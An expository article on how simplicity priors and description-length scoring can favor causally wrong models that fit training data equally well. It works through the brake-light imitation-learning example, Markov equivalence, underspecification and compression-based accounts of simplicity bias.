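# When simplicity priors favor causally wrong models that fit training data equally well

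## Description length, causal models and the brake light example

In machine learning, more than one model usually fits the same recorded data. A common way to choose among them is to use a simplicity prior, a preference set before seeing any data that gives more weight to models with shorter descriptions. The chosen model can predict the recorded data perfectly and still be wrong about what causes what. The standard example comes from driving.

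*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two neural networks that learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. The first network receives the full camera image, including the dashboard, and the second receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both reach a low error on the recordings, but only the second drives well on the road. The dashboard has an indicator light that comes on as soon as the driver presses the brake, and the first network has learned to brake when that light is on. If a pedestrian steps into the road, the light is off because nobody has braked yet, so the network does not brake and the light stays off.

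### Policies, demonstrations and support

A policy is a function from an observation (here, a camera image) to an action (here, braking or not). Behavioral cloning is the simplest way to learn a policy from an expert. Engineers record pairs of observations and expert actions, then use supervised learning to train the policy to predict the action from the observation. The training distribution is the probability distribution these pairs come from, and its support is the set of input combinations that have positive probability under it.

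Suppose the image can be reduced to two facts, whether there is a hazard ahead and whether the brake light is on. Suppose also that the driver brakes for every hazard and for nothing else, and that each frame shows the light after the driver has reacted. Then only two of the four possible combinations appear in the recordings, a hazard with the light on and no hazard with the light off.

| Hazard ahead | Brake light | In the support? | "Brake for a hazard" | "Brake when the light is on" |
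|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | on | yes | brake | brake |
| no | off | yes | do not brake | do not brake |
| yes | off | no | brake | do not brake |
| no | on | no | do not brake | brake |

The two rules agree everywhere in the support, so more recordings of the same driver will never distinguish them. They disagree on the two rows outside the support, and the pedestrian case is the third row.

The light rule fits real recordings less exactly. If the camera captures each frame a moment before the pedal moves, the light lags the foot by one frame, so the rule makes two mistakes per stop, one when the driver starts to brake and one when the driver lets go. With stops of fifty frames, that is still a very good fit.

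De Haan and colleagues later reproduced the failure in simulated control tasks, and it remains a problem. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) call it a persistent hazard of imitation learning and list several fixes. No one has shown that any of these fixes carries over from one instance to another.

### Description length and the two-part score

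Comparing the lengths of two rules requires a code. In a small example code, a rule is a list of signals that must all be on for the car to brake, and the only signals are "the brake light is on" and "the car is moving". The codeword 10 adds the first signal to the list, 11 adds the second, and 0 ends the list. "Always brake" is then 0, which is one bit. "Brake when the light is on" is 100, which is three bits, and "brake when the light is on and the car is moving" is 10110, which is five. The last rule could also be written with its signals in the other order or with one of them repeated, so the same function can have several descriptions. The usual convention, which *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) states formally, is that a function's description length is the length of its shortest description.

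The codewords need no commas between them because none is the beginning of another, which makes the code a prefix code. Grünwald points out in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that the set 0, 10, 01 is not a prefix code, since a reader who sees a 0 cannot tell whether it is a whole codeword or the start of 01.

Prefix codes matter here because they satisfy the Kraft inequality. If L is the length of a codeword in bits, the sum of 2^(-L) over all the codewords is at most 1. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, proves this by treating each codeword as the first binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. A codeword of L bits then corresponds to an interval of width 2^(-L), and the intervals cannot overlap because no codeword begins another. In the small code above, there are 2^k lists of k signals, each 2k + 1 bits long, so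 the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which equals 1.

Weights that add up to no more than 1 can serve as probabilities, so the simplicity prior gives a model with a description of L bits a weight of about 2^(-L). Each extra bit halves the weight, so the three-bit rule gets 1/8 and the five-bit rule gets 1/32.

A short rule that predicts badly is of little use, so the data need a say as well. The minimum description length principle (MDL), which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978 on, puts both considerations in the same unit. In its simplest version, the two-part code, the best model H for data D is the one that minimizes

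L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits that describe the model and L(D | H) the number that describe the data with the model's help. For a model that assigns probabilities, the second term is −log₂ P(D | H), so data that the model makes probable are cheap. Minimizing the sum is the same as maximizing 2^(-L(H)) × P(D | H), the prior weight times the probability of the data.

If each rule gives probability 0.99 to the action it picks, a frame it gets right takes about 0.0145 bits to encode, and a frame it gets wrong takes about 6.6. Over 1,000 frames, a rule with no mistakes needs 14.5 bits for the data, while a rule with ten mistakes needs about 81. A longer rule that removes those ten mistakes therefore gives a shorter total description if the rule itself takes fewer than 66 extra bits to describe. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) describes the model term as a penalty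 that a longer description must offset by reducing the data term.

When two models fit the data equally well, the data terms cancel and their relative weight depends only on L(H). If one model is 20 bits shorter, it has about a million times the weight of the other before any frames are seen, and that ratio is the same after a million frames.

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, quotes Newton's view that "nature is pleased with simplicity" and notes that modern formal measures also give simpler hypotheses a higher prior probability, though for reasons to do with overfitting. Grünwald rejects the inference that shorter models are therefore more likely to be true. He a treats MDL as a strategy for learning from limited data, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false. He considers it clever because simple models chosen on small samples tend to predict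 well on future data from the same source. This argument does not cover a cloned policy that takes over the pedals, because its data no longer come from the same source.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the choice of language

The small code has no word for a pedestrian, so "brake for a hazard" cannot be described in it. The rule might take two or three bits in a language with a word for hazards, but millions in a language with words only for pixels. Which rule a simplicity prior favors therefore seems to depend on an arbitrary choice of vocabulary.

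The standard reply is to use a language that can express any computation. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it on a fixed universal computer, one that can simulate any other. No program can calculate this number for every input, so in practice people use more limited codes. But the definition does limit how much the choice of language matters. Suppose the shortest LISP program for some object has n bits. A Python programmer can write a LISP interpreter in Python, append the LISP program, and get a Python description of n bits plus the length of the interpreter. The interpreter's length does not depend on the object. The same argument works in the other direction, so the two measures never differ by more than a constant. This is the invariance theorem, and Bédard adds that the constant "may be large, but for strings large enough, it is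 irrelevant".

John Tromp has measured the size of this constant in some cases. *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp, 2006) gives a 210-bit interpreter for a minimal programming language, written in that language itself, and compares it with Roger Penrose's universal Turing machine, which takes 5,495 bits. Tromp's page *Binary Lambda Calculus* gives an 829-bit interpreter for Brainfuck, a language of eight instructions. Although 829 bits is negligible next to a gigabyte of driving video, it has a large effect on the prior, because adding a constant to the complexity multiplies the weight by a constant, as *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes. A shift of 829 bits changes the weight by a factor of 2^829, a number with 250 digits.

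Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, hold that the choice of machine is a problem only for short sequences, because with enough data the bits that a better model saves will outgrow any fixed constant. This argument applies only when one model fits the data better than the other. If two models fit exactly equally well, neither saves bits over the other, however long the recording, so the constant continues to affect which model the prior favors.

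*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) uses Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle to illustrate how description length depends on the choice of language. An emerald is grue if it is green and has already been observed, or blue and has not. Every emerald seen so far fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The green hypothesis is shorter on a natural universal machine, but one can build another machine on which the grue hypothesis is shorter. The next emerald observed will decide between the two hypotheses, whereas the next recording of the same careful driver will still show the brake light and the hazard together.

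Invariance is also harder to rely on when the model has to act. For pure prediction, the guarantee is solid. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, explains that when a predictor with this kind of prior is run on a computable deterministic sequence, the sequence's complexity bounds the number of errors, and changing the machine changes that bound only by a constant. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, found that an unlucky or adversarial choice of machine can make AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses such a prior to choose its actions, misbehave drastically. These are worst cases, and nobody would pick such a machine on purpose. Still, a cloned driver is closer to the agent than to the predictor, because its braking affects what its camera records next and no one corrects it after each mistake.

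### Causal models and interventions

Probabilities over recorded frames cannot express the difference between the two braking rules. A causal model can. It says how each variable is set by its causes, and therefore what happens when someone changes a variable from outside. De Haan and colleagues use the standard form: a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and for each variable a function that computes its value from its causes plus some random noise. For the careful driver, leaving out the noise, the model is short:

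- Hazard = yes in 10% of frames
- Brake = Hazard
- Light = Brake

The equals sign assigns the value on the right to the variable on the left, as in a computer program, so the light's value depends on the brake's but not the other way around.

An intervention, written do(X), sets the variable X from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. This removes the arrows into X from the causal graph and leaves the rest unchanged. In the brake light example, a mechanic could intervene on the lamp by disconnecting it from the pedal and wiring it to a separate switch.

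In the recordings, the driver is braking in every frame where the light is on, so P(brake | light on) = 1. If the mechanic switches the lamp on and leaves it on, this has no effect on the driver, who still brakes only for hazards, in 10% of frames, so P(brake | do(light on)) = 0.1. The probability is also 0.1 if the mechanic switches the lamp off permanently, although P(brake | light off) = 0 in the recordings.

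In a rival model, the hazard turns on the light, and the light makes the driver brake. This model also produces frames with all three variables on 10% of the time and all three off 90% of the time, so it fits any recording of this driver as well as the first model does. But it is the causal reading of "brake when the light is on", so it implies that P(brake | do(light on)) = 1.

With the one-frame lag described earlier, the light in the current frame is an effect of braking in the previous frame. It correlates with current braking only because the hazard lasts longer than one frame. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the example in this form, with the road hazard as the common cause of the braking and the light. If each stop lasts fifty frames, P(brake | light on) drops to 0.98, and P(brake | do(light on)) is still 0.1.

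A policy needs to be correct under interventions on the brake light, even if nobody ever rewires it, because putting the policy in control has much the same effect. In the recordings, the expert's foot controlled the light. Now the policy's own output does, which breaks the old link between the light and what the expert would do. De Haan and colleagues treat any such change in the observations as an intervention on them, so a policy that gets P(action | do(observation)) right is safe from the change.

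They also prove a partial converse. Under a technical condition called faithfulness, which rules out independences in the data that the graph does not show, a learner that agrees with the expert on every intervention must have the expert's causal graph. The result requires agreement on every intervention, so a policy that meets only a few new combinations on the road could have the wrong graph and still act correctly. The light rule fails because the combination it gets wrong, a hazard with the light off, occurs at the start of every stop.

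Description length is the number of bits needed to write a model down. Interventions test whether the model has the causes right. When two models fit the data equally well, a simplicity prior favors the shorter one, even if its causal structure is wrong. When does the shorter model give wrong answers under intervention?

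## How a right and a wrong model come to fit the same data

The brake light example is small enough to list every rule that fits the demonstrations. Here the hazard is a pedestrian. P = 1 means a pedestrian is ahead, and L = 1 means the brake light is on. The demonstrations contain two patterns: P = 0 and L = 0 without braking, and P = 1 and L = 1 with braking. There are sixteen possible rules for deciding from P and L whether to brake (1) or not (0), and four of them match both patterns.

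| Rule | P=0, L=0 (recorded) | P=1, L=1 (recorded) | P=1, L=0 (missing) | P=0, L=1 (missing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| L | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| P AND L | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| P OR L | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One frame in which the driver brakes for a pedestrian while the light is off would rule out both L and (P AND L). One frame in which the light is on, the road is clear and the driver does not brake would rule out both L and (P OR L). Both frames are needed to leave only P. With the first frame alone, (P OR L) also remains, and a car that follows it stops for the pedestrian but never moves off, because it keeps braking in response to its own brake light.

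With n binary inputs there are 2^n patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each. If the demonstrations fix the answer for m patterns, the other 2^n − m are free, so 2^(2^n − m) rules fit the demonstrations equally well. In the two-input case, that is 2^(4 − 2) = 4. Ten inputs give 1,024 patterns, and a recording that covers 1,000 of them still leaves 2^24 rules, or about 16.8 million. Each new pattern halves the number of rules that fit, but repeats don't change it.

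### The support condition

If a rival rule agrees with the driver's rule on every input in the support, it also fits every recording the driver can produce. If the two disagree on an input with probability p, the rival makes a mistake each time that input appears, about once every 1/p frames. So a deterministic rule fits the data exactly as well as the driver's rule if and only if the two agree on the support. Different goals can also fit equally well, when they call for the same actions in every training situation.

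A short recording can also miss a combination that would distinguish the two models, even though the combination has a nonzero probability. Suppose a pedestrian appears with the light off in one frame in 10,000, independently from frame to frame. A recording of 10,000 frames then has a 37% chance of missing the combination, and one of 100,000 frames has a chance of about 0.005%. Collecting more of the same data helps in this case, but if the combination has zero probability, someone has to supply it deliberately.

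### Markov equivalence

Full support is enough to identify a deterministic rule but not a causal model. Suppose it rains in 20% of recorded frames, and the wipers are on in 90% of the rainy frames and 10% of the dry ones. All four combinations of rain and wiper state occur, so the data have full support. A model in which rain causes wiping and a model in which wiping causes rain can both reproduce these frequencies. In the second model, the wipers are on in 26% of frames, and it rains in about 69% of the frames with the wipers on and 2.7% of the others. If someone switches the wipers on by hand, the first model predicts a 20% chance of rain and the second predicts about 69%.

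*Causal Foundation Models* (2026) groups models that produce the same observational distribution into one equivalence class, and calls a causal quantity identifiable if it has the same value for every model in the class. The chance of rain after someone turns on the wipers is not identifiable from the recorded frames.

In *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, Verma and Pearl (1990) worked out when two causal graphs fit the same data equally well. They call two graphs equivalent if both can produce the same set of probability distributions. With two variables, the graphs a → b and b → a are equivalent by Bayes' rule, since P(a)P(b|a) and P(b)P(a|b) both equal the joint probability of a and b. This property is now usually called Markov equivalence, and two graphs have it if they imply the same conditional independences.

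Verma and Pearl's test needs only the drawings. Two graphs are equivalent if and only if they have

- the same skeleton, meaning the same links once the arrowheads are gone, and
- the same uncoupled colliders, meaning places where two arrows meet at a variable and no link joins the variables they come from.

In the chains a → b → c and a ← b ← c and the fork a ← b → c, a and c are independent once b is known, so this independence can't distinguish the three. In the collider a → b ← c, a and c are independent at first and become dependent once b is known. For example, if pedestrians and red traffic lights occur independently and both make a driver brake, then a driver braking at a green light has probably seen a pedestrian. A learner can use this pattern to recover some arrows without an experiment.

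Verma and Pearl's test is easy to get wrong by eye. In *Causal Machine Learning*, Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) use a graph in which the season affects both the sprinkler and the rain, and these two make the pavement slippery. Flipping the arrows, so that slipperiness comes first, changes the independences because it removes the collider at slipperiness, but they write that the independences stay the same. Either of the two arrows at the season can be flipped without changing the independences, but not both, so the equivalence class contains three graphs.

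The two causal models of the brake light also fail the test because their skeletons differ. One runs from hazard to brake to light, and the other from hazard to light to brake. They fit the recordings equally well only because the light copies the pedal perfectly. If the bulb fails in 1% of braking frames, the recordings contain hazards with braking and no light, which the second model cannot produce. Verma and Pearl cite a result that such coincidental independences have probability zero under reasonable assumptions about how the probabilities arise in nature, but engineers wire indicator lights to be exact copies.

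A failing bulb rules out some wrong models, but not the fully reversed chain, in which the light causes braking and braking causes the hazard. This chain is Markov equivalent to the true one, so it fits the data equally well however unreliable the bulb and the driver are. A person rejects it immediately, but only by using knowledge about pedestrians that is not in the recordings.

The number of causal graphs that fit the same data equally well, which together form a Markov equivalence class, depends on how densely the graphs are linked. *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman, 2025) reports that for small graphs the average class has fewer than four members, and *On the number and size of Markov equivalence classes* (2022) proves that the expected class size stays bounded for arbitrarily large graphs. Both results treat every graph as equally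 likely, which puts almost all the weight on graphs with very many links. Real causal structures are probably sparser, and Jahn and colleagues prove that for sparse random graphs the classes become exponentially large. They do this by counting arrows that can be reversed independently of one another. Thirty such arrows already give 2^30 graphs, about a billion.

### Hidden common causes

All of this assumes that the data include every common cause. Suppose the driving log records the wipers and the car's speed but not the rain. Drivers slow down in the rain, so the wipers predict low speed, and a model in which the wipers slow the car fits the log well. Knowing the order of events does not help much because, as Verma and Pearl point out, when the timing rules out the only arrow that fits, one can still suppose an unknown common cause of both variables.

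Hidden causes also greatly increase the number of models that fit the data equally well. Jahn and colleagues show that for random graphs of n variables that allow hidden causes, the expected class size is at least 2 to the power of a constant times n². The members of a class no longer share a skeleton, because a hidden cause can account for a correlation between two variables with or without a direct arrow between them.

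*Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026) tests forecasting models on pairs of simulated systems in which X and Y have matching means, variances and covariance. Raising X by one unit raises Y by 1 in one system, and by 0.5, 0.25 or 0 in the other. When the effect can't be identified from the data, ordinary least squares recovers −1% of the difference between the two systems, which is zero apart from noise. Among pretrained forecasters, Chronos-2 recovers 2–17% and TiRex-2 recovers 5–6%. Giving nearly the same answer for both systems is correct here, since nothing in the data distinguishes them.

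In a variant where the effect is identifiable, least squares recovers all of the difference, Chronos-2 recovers 75% and TiRex-2 recovers 34%. A wrong causal answer can therefore arise because the right and wrong models fit the data equally well, or because the learner fails to use evidence in the data. A better learner would help only in the second case.

### Losses that depend only on prediction

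A more flexible model does not remove the ambiguity. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) define a class of causal models built from neural networks and prove that it can represent any causal model over finitely many discrete variables, including all its predictions about interventions. They also prove that, without further assumptions, almost every true system has some network in the class that matches its observational distribution perfectly but predicts the effects of interventions incorrectly. To address this, they restrict the networks to a known causal graph.

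Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, apply the same idea to language models. They call it "Rung Collapse" when a model answers a question about P(Y | do(X)) with reasoning that only supports P(Y | X). The name refers to Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, where observing is the lowest rung and intervening is the next. They argue that neither next-token training nor rewards for correct final answers can distinguish the two kinds of reasoning when both give the same output.

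The proof compares a world where X causes Y with one where a hidden variable C causes both X and Y, and X has no effect on Y. Both worlds can have the same P(Y | X). The next-token loss depends only on the probability of each token given the tokens before it, so Chang and Geng conclude that its gradient is the same in both worlds. They also note that two chains of reasoning that reach the same answer receive the same reward, so training reinforces them equally.

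The step about next-token loss requires the whole training text to have the same distribution in both worlds, which is a stronger assumption than equal P(Y | X). It is plausible if the text is a table of patient records listing who took a drug and who recovered, but false if the text also includes a report of a randomized trial, because the trial would have come out differently in the two worlds. Chang and Geng cite *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) for support. But *Causal Parrots* conjectures that when language models answer causal questions correctly, it is because text states causal facts and the models learned the correlations among those statements. Zečević and colleagues regard this as recitation, but it still means that the training text can differ between two worlds whose patient records look identical.

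There is some evidence that passive training can teach a model to do more than repeat its training data. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) used behavioral cloning to train an agent on records of an expert who first intervened on each of five variables and then used the results to maximize one of them. Variable D never influenced variable E in the training systems but was the strongest influence on E in the test systems, where the agent still earned close to the best possible reward. To do this, the agent had to run its own interventions at test time rather than only observe.

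Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, trained small GPT-style models to predict the results of interventions from four records in the prompt. In the 50 test worlds, a hidden common cause made X and Y correlate negatively although raising X raises Y. A model given four intervention records got the direction right in 41 worlds, and a model given four observational records did so in 7. The observational model's low score is unsurprising, since observational records cannot identify the effect when the common cause is hidden, and Xun chose worlds where the correlation and the effect have opposite signs.

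In the mixed case, with two observational and two interventional records, the model was right in only 18 worlds. When Xun deleted the observational records from the prompt, it was right in 7 of 9. The model had learned to use interventions, but the correlations in the prompt overrode them.

The claim about rewards is correct, but only for questions on which both kinds of reasoning give the same answer. This is the support condition again, applied to questions instead of camera frames. Training on questions like Xun's, where correlation and effect have opposite signs, would reward the two differently. On Chang and Geng's own 1,360 scenarios, the rate of Rung Collapse ranged from 17.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.9% for Claude Sonnet 3.5, with GPT-5.2 at 3.7%. These models got causal information from somewhere, but we can't tell from the scores whether they reason with it or recite it.

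### Near ties and overfitting

In a near tie, one model fits slightly better, and its total advantage grows with the amount of data. With the one-frame lag described earlier, the light rule is wrong in 0.4% of frames, which is 4 mistakes in 1,000 frames and 4,000 in a million. A long enough recording will therefore favor the pedestrian rule, provided the learner considers it.

Statisticians formalize this idea as the Rashomon set. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines it as the set of all models whose error is within a chosen tolerance ε of a reference model's error. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the light rule and the pedestrian rule are in the same set. Models in the set can disagree about individual cases, which is called predictive multiplicity. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes corrections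 that reduce this disagreement but lose some accuracy. Models that agree can still be causally wrong, though, since every driving policy in a set can brake for the light.

Overfitting is a separate problem. An overfitted model has learned accidents of its sample, such as a rule that brakes at frames 17 and 402 because the driver happened to brake there. It fails on the next recording of the same driver, so engineers can catch it by testing on data they held back from training. The light rule passes that test because the held-back recordings have the same support.

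### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues at Google (2022) made this weakness of held-back data widely known in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many distinct predictors that do equally well on test data from the training distribution. They ran the same pipeline repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the initial weights, and compared the resulting models on stress tests outside the training distribution.

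In the 2020 preprint of that paper, fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ImageNet test set, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. The ordinary test scores were too close to justify preferring one copy over another, although some copies classified pixelated images much more accurately.

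The preprint also gives an example without a neural network. In the simplest epidemic model, early case numbers grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Growth of 10% a day fits both β = 0.3 with D = 5 and β = 0.15 with D = 20. With the first pair, each early case infects 1.5 others and the epidemic eventually reaches about 58% of the population. With the second, each early case infects 3 others and the epidemic reaches about 94%.

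D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failures, in which a misleading cue improves the fit. Suppose the driver brakes for pedestrians whom glare hides from the camera. The brake light then carries information that the rest of the image lacks, and a policy that uses it predicts the driver better than any policy that ignores it. Because the wrong model fits the data better than the right one, a prior is not choosing between equally good fits.

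Later work has mostly applied the idea to practical problems. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds the variation between random seeds to the statistical tests that medical imaging researchers use to claim one model beats another, so these claims need stronger evidence. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) looks for underspecification in a prostate cancer model by checking whether predicted risk consistently rises or consistently falls as a single input increases.

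Results on random seeds are more reassuring for language models. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to five existing ones, for models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, and found highly consistent training dynamics apart from a few outlier runs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how far next-token predictions diverge between models trained with different seeds. Late in training, the predictions became more similar again, but only among the larger models.

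Both studies measure agreement, so retraining with new seeds can reveal that two rules fit the data equally well only if different seeds lead to different rules. If the training procedure always produces the shorter rule, all fifty copies of a driving policy could brake in response to the light, and the variation between seeds would be close to zero.

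## How description length chooses between the two models

A learner that scores models by description length adds the bits for the model to the bits for the data. The bits for the model are fixed, but the bits for the data grow with every new frame, so the choice between a short wrong model and a longer right one can depend on how much data there is.

Let L(p) be the length of model p in bits, and let c(p) be the average number of bits it needs to encode one example. After N examples, the expected total is

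L(p) + N × c(p).

Plotted against N, this is a straight line that starts at L(p) and rises by c(p) per example. If the wrong model is shorter but fits slightly worse, its line starts lower and climbs faster. The two lines cross at

N* = (L_right − L_wrong) / (c_wrong − c_right).

The numerator is the number of extra bits needed to describe the right model, and the denominator is the number of bits that model saves on each example. The wrong model has the lower total until the number of examples reaches N*, after which the right model does.

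### Three cases with a 200-bit gap

Suppose that in some code the light rule takes 40 bits and the pedestrian rule takes 240. Treat the frames as independent, and let each rule be as confident as its record justifies, so that a rule with an error rate of 1% gives probability 0.99 to the action it picks. A rule with error rate ε then costs

−ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits per frame. For ε = 0.01 this is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.081 bits. A rule that never errs costs nothing.

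| Case | Light rule, bits per frame | Pedestrian rule, bits per frame | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rule errs | 0 | 0 | Light rule, always by 200 bits |
| Light rule errs on 1 frame in 100 | 0.081 | 0 | Light rule up to about 2,475 frames, then pedestrian rule |
| Light rule errs on 1 in 100, pedestrian rule on 5 in 100 | 0.081 | 0.286 | Light rule, by a growing margin |

When neither rule errs, they fit the data equally well and the lines are parallel. The simplicity prior initially favors the light rule by 2^200 to 1 (about 10^60 to 1), and the odds are the same after a billion frames.

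Frames in which the driver brakes for a pedestrian with the light off would distinguish the two rules. If both rules are 99% confident, each such frame shifts the odds by about 6.6 bits toward the pedestrian rule, so 31 of them outweigh the light rule's 200-bit advantage. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain why a few examples can have such a large effect. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, but if 1,024 rules are equally likely and only one fits the example, that label removes ten bits of uncertainty about the rule.

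When only the light rule errs, the switch comes at 200 / 0.081, or about 2,475 frames. The change is fairly abrupt, with expected odds of about 1,000 to 1 for the light rule at 2,350 frames and about 1,000 to 1 against it at 2,600. In a particular recording, the switch comes at around the light rule's 25th mistake, which can easily happen a few hundred frames earlier or later.

Real video frames are not independent. At thirty frames a second, 2,475 consecutive frames last 82 seconds and may contain only about five stops, so N is better treated as the number of separate driving situations. The 200-bit gap is also small. If recognizing a pedestrian from pixels took a million more bits than recognizing a lamp, the switch would come after about 12 million frames, or nearly five days of continuous video.

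The last row of the table fits the earlier example in which glare hides pedestrians from the camera. Collecting more of the same data increases the lead of the light rule, which is the wrong model, from 200 bits at the start to about 406 bits after 1,000 frames and about 2,256 bits after 10,000.

### The window in which the robust model wins

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use this trade-off to predict which features a neural network will rely on. They first split the cost per example into two parts:

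c(p) = H(p*) + D(p* ‖ p).

Here p* is the true distribution of labels given inputs. H(p*) is its entropy, the number of bits that even a perfect model would need because the labels are noisy. D(p* ‖ p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits that come from using p instead of p*. The entropy is the same for every model, so only the divergences matter in the comparison. The divergence is an average over training inputs, so a mistake on an input that never occurs in training adds nothing to it.

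Their data come from a mixture of environments in which the same cue can relate to the label in different ways. In driving, the environments could be cars with different wiring. In most of them the indicator lights up when the driver brakes, and in the rest it goes dark. Marty and colleagues compare three kinds of model:

- The spurious model uses the simple cue and averages over the environments. In the driving example, it reads every indicator as if it had the common wiring.
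- The robust model uses only causal features, such as the pedestrian.
- The Bayes-optimal model uses everything. It recognizes the car from other details of the dashboard and reads the indicator accordingly. This gives the best predictions on the training mixture, but it can fail in a car it has never seen.

The spurious model is usually the shortest and the Bayes-optimal model the longest. If the longer models also fit the data better, the spurious model has the lowest total description length below a dataset size N_min, the robust model between N_min and N_max, and the Bayes-optimal model above N_max.

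For example, suppose the spurious model takes 40 bits and is wrong on 5% of frames, the robust model takes 240 bits and is wrong on 1%, and the Bayes-optimal model takes 1,240 bits and is never wrong. Then N_min is 200 / 0.206, about 973 frames, and N_max is 1,000 / 0.081, about 12,377 frames. The window can also be empty. If the Bayes-optimal model took only 300 bits, it would overtake the spurious model at about 908 frames, and the robust model would never have the lowest total.

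Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the training data can sometimes make a model more robust, because the complicated environment-specific solution then takes more bits to describe than it saves in encoding the data. An engineer who wanted to use this would need the description lengths to work out roughly which training-set sizes have this effect.

### Measuring description length by prequential coding

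The size of a network's weight file is a poor measure of how simple its rule is, because the file is the same size whatever the network has learned. Marty and colleagues instead use prequential coding, which sends data without explicitly sending the model.

Donoway and Joren's paper describes the coding method as a protocol between two people. Alice has a set of images with their labels, and Bob has only the images. They start with identical copies of an untrained network and agree on exactly how to train it. Alice encodes the first label using the network's prediction for it, which takes −log₂ q bits if the network gave that label probability q. Bob decodes the label, and both train their copies on it. They repeat this for each remaining label. At the end, Bob has all the labels and the same trained network as Alice.

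The total number of bits covers both the labels and the network. To isolate the network's share, Marty and colleagues subtract the bits that the final network would have needed for the same labels:

L(p_N) ≈ Σ [−log₂ p_i(y_i | x_i) + log₂ p_N(y_i | x_i)].

In this formula, p_i is the network just before it trains on example i, and p_N is the final network. On a graph of the bits needed to encode each label, L(p_N) is the area between the learning curve and its final level. If a network guesses with even odds for 40 frames and then predicts every label correctly with certainty, its rule is 40 bits long, and if it needs 240 frames to get there, the rule is 240 bits long. By this measure, a simple rule is one that the network learns from few examples. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) also makes this connection.

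Retraining after every label would take too long, so researchers retrain only at certain dataset sizes and use each network to encode the next block of labels. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) used this method to encode the labels of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, in 4,100 bits, about 2% of what the labels take without a model.

The number of bits for the labels is exact, but the network's share is an estimate. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) calls this kind of estimate practically useful but not rigorous. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* proves that, under one condition, the average difference is at least the description length of the trained weights. That length is measured in a code based on how often the training procedure produces each set of weights. The condition fails if the network underfits, or if it memorizes so strongly that the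 weights almost reveal the labels. Among the paper's 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images, three badly underfitted ones had negative values, which cannot be lengths.

The result also depends on what one subtracts. Sending 1,000 labels that come from coin flips takes at least about 1,000 bits. A network that has memorized them needs almost no bits to encode them afterwards, so the formula above attributes about 1,000 bits to the model. Donoway and colleagues instead subtract the bits the final network needs to encode new test data, which is still 1,000 here. Their measure therefore gives about zero, because it counts only what generalizes. They also point out that a different learning rate can change the result, even with the same data and the same starting network.

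### The colored-digit test

To test their theory, Marty and colleagues built a task from small images of handwritten digits. The network has to decide whether the digit is at least 5. Each image has three features:

- The shape of the digit determines the label, although the researchers can flip a chosen share of the labels to make shape less reliable.
- The color of the digit depends on the label and the environment. In one environment green means a small digit and red a large one, and in the other the colors are reversed.
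- A watermark in the rightmost column of pixels reveals the environment. Each environment has its own bank of random 32-bit patterns, so using the watermark means memorizing which patterns belong to which environment.

The first experiment tests N_min. The images have no watermark, the labels have no noise, and 75% of the images come from one environment. Color alone therefore predicts the label with 75% accuracy, so a model that uses only color needs about 0.81 bits per image to encode the labels, while a model that recognizes digits perfectly needs none. The theory predicts that networks will use color when the dataset is small and switch to shape when it is large enough.

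The second experiment tests N_max. The environments are equally common, so color alone doesn't predict the label. The researchers flip 15% of the labels, which limits shape to 85% accuracy, or a loss of about 0.61 bits per image. But a network that has memorized the two banks of 50 patterns can determine the label exactly from color and watermark together. The theory predicts a switch from shape to the watermark in this experiment.

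To estimate the length of each candidate, Marty and colleagues trained networks on copies of the data with every feature except one shuffled. They also included partly trained networks, since a rough digit reader takes fewer bits to describe than a good one. The predicted switch is the dataset size at which a candidate that uses one feature replaces a candidate that uses another as the one with the lowest total length. To find the actual switch, they trained new networks on datasets of many sizes, shuffled one feature at a time across the test images, and measured how much accuracy dropped.

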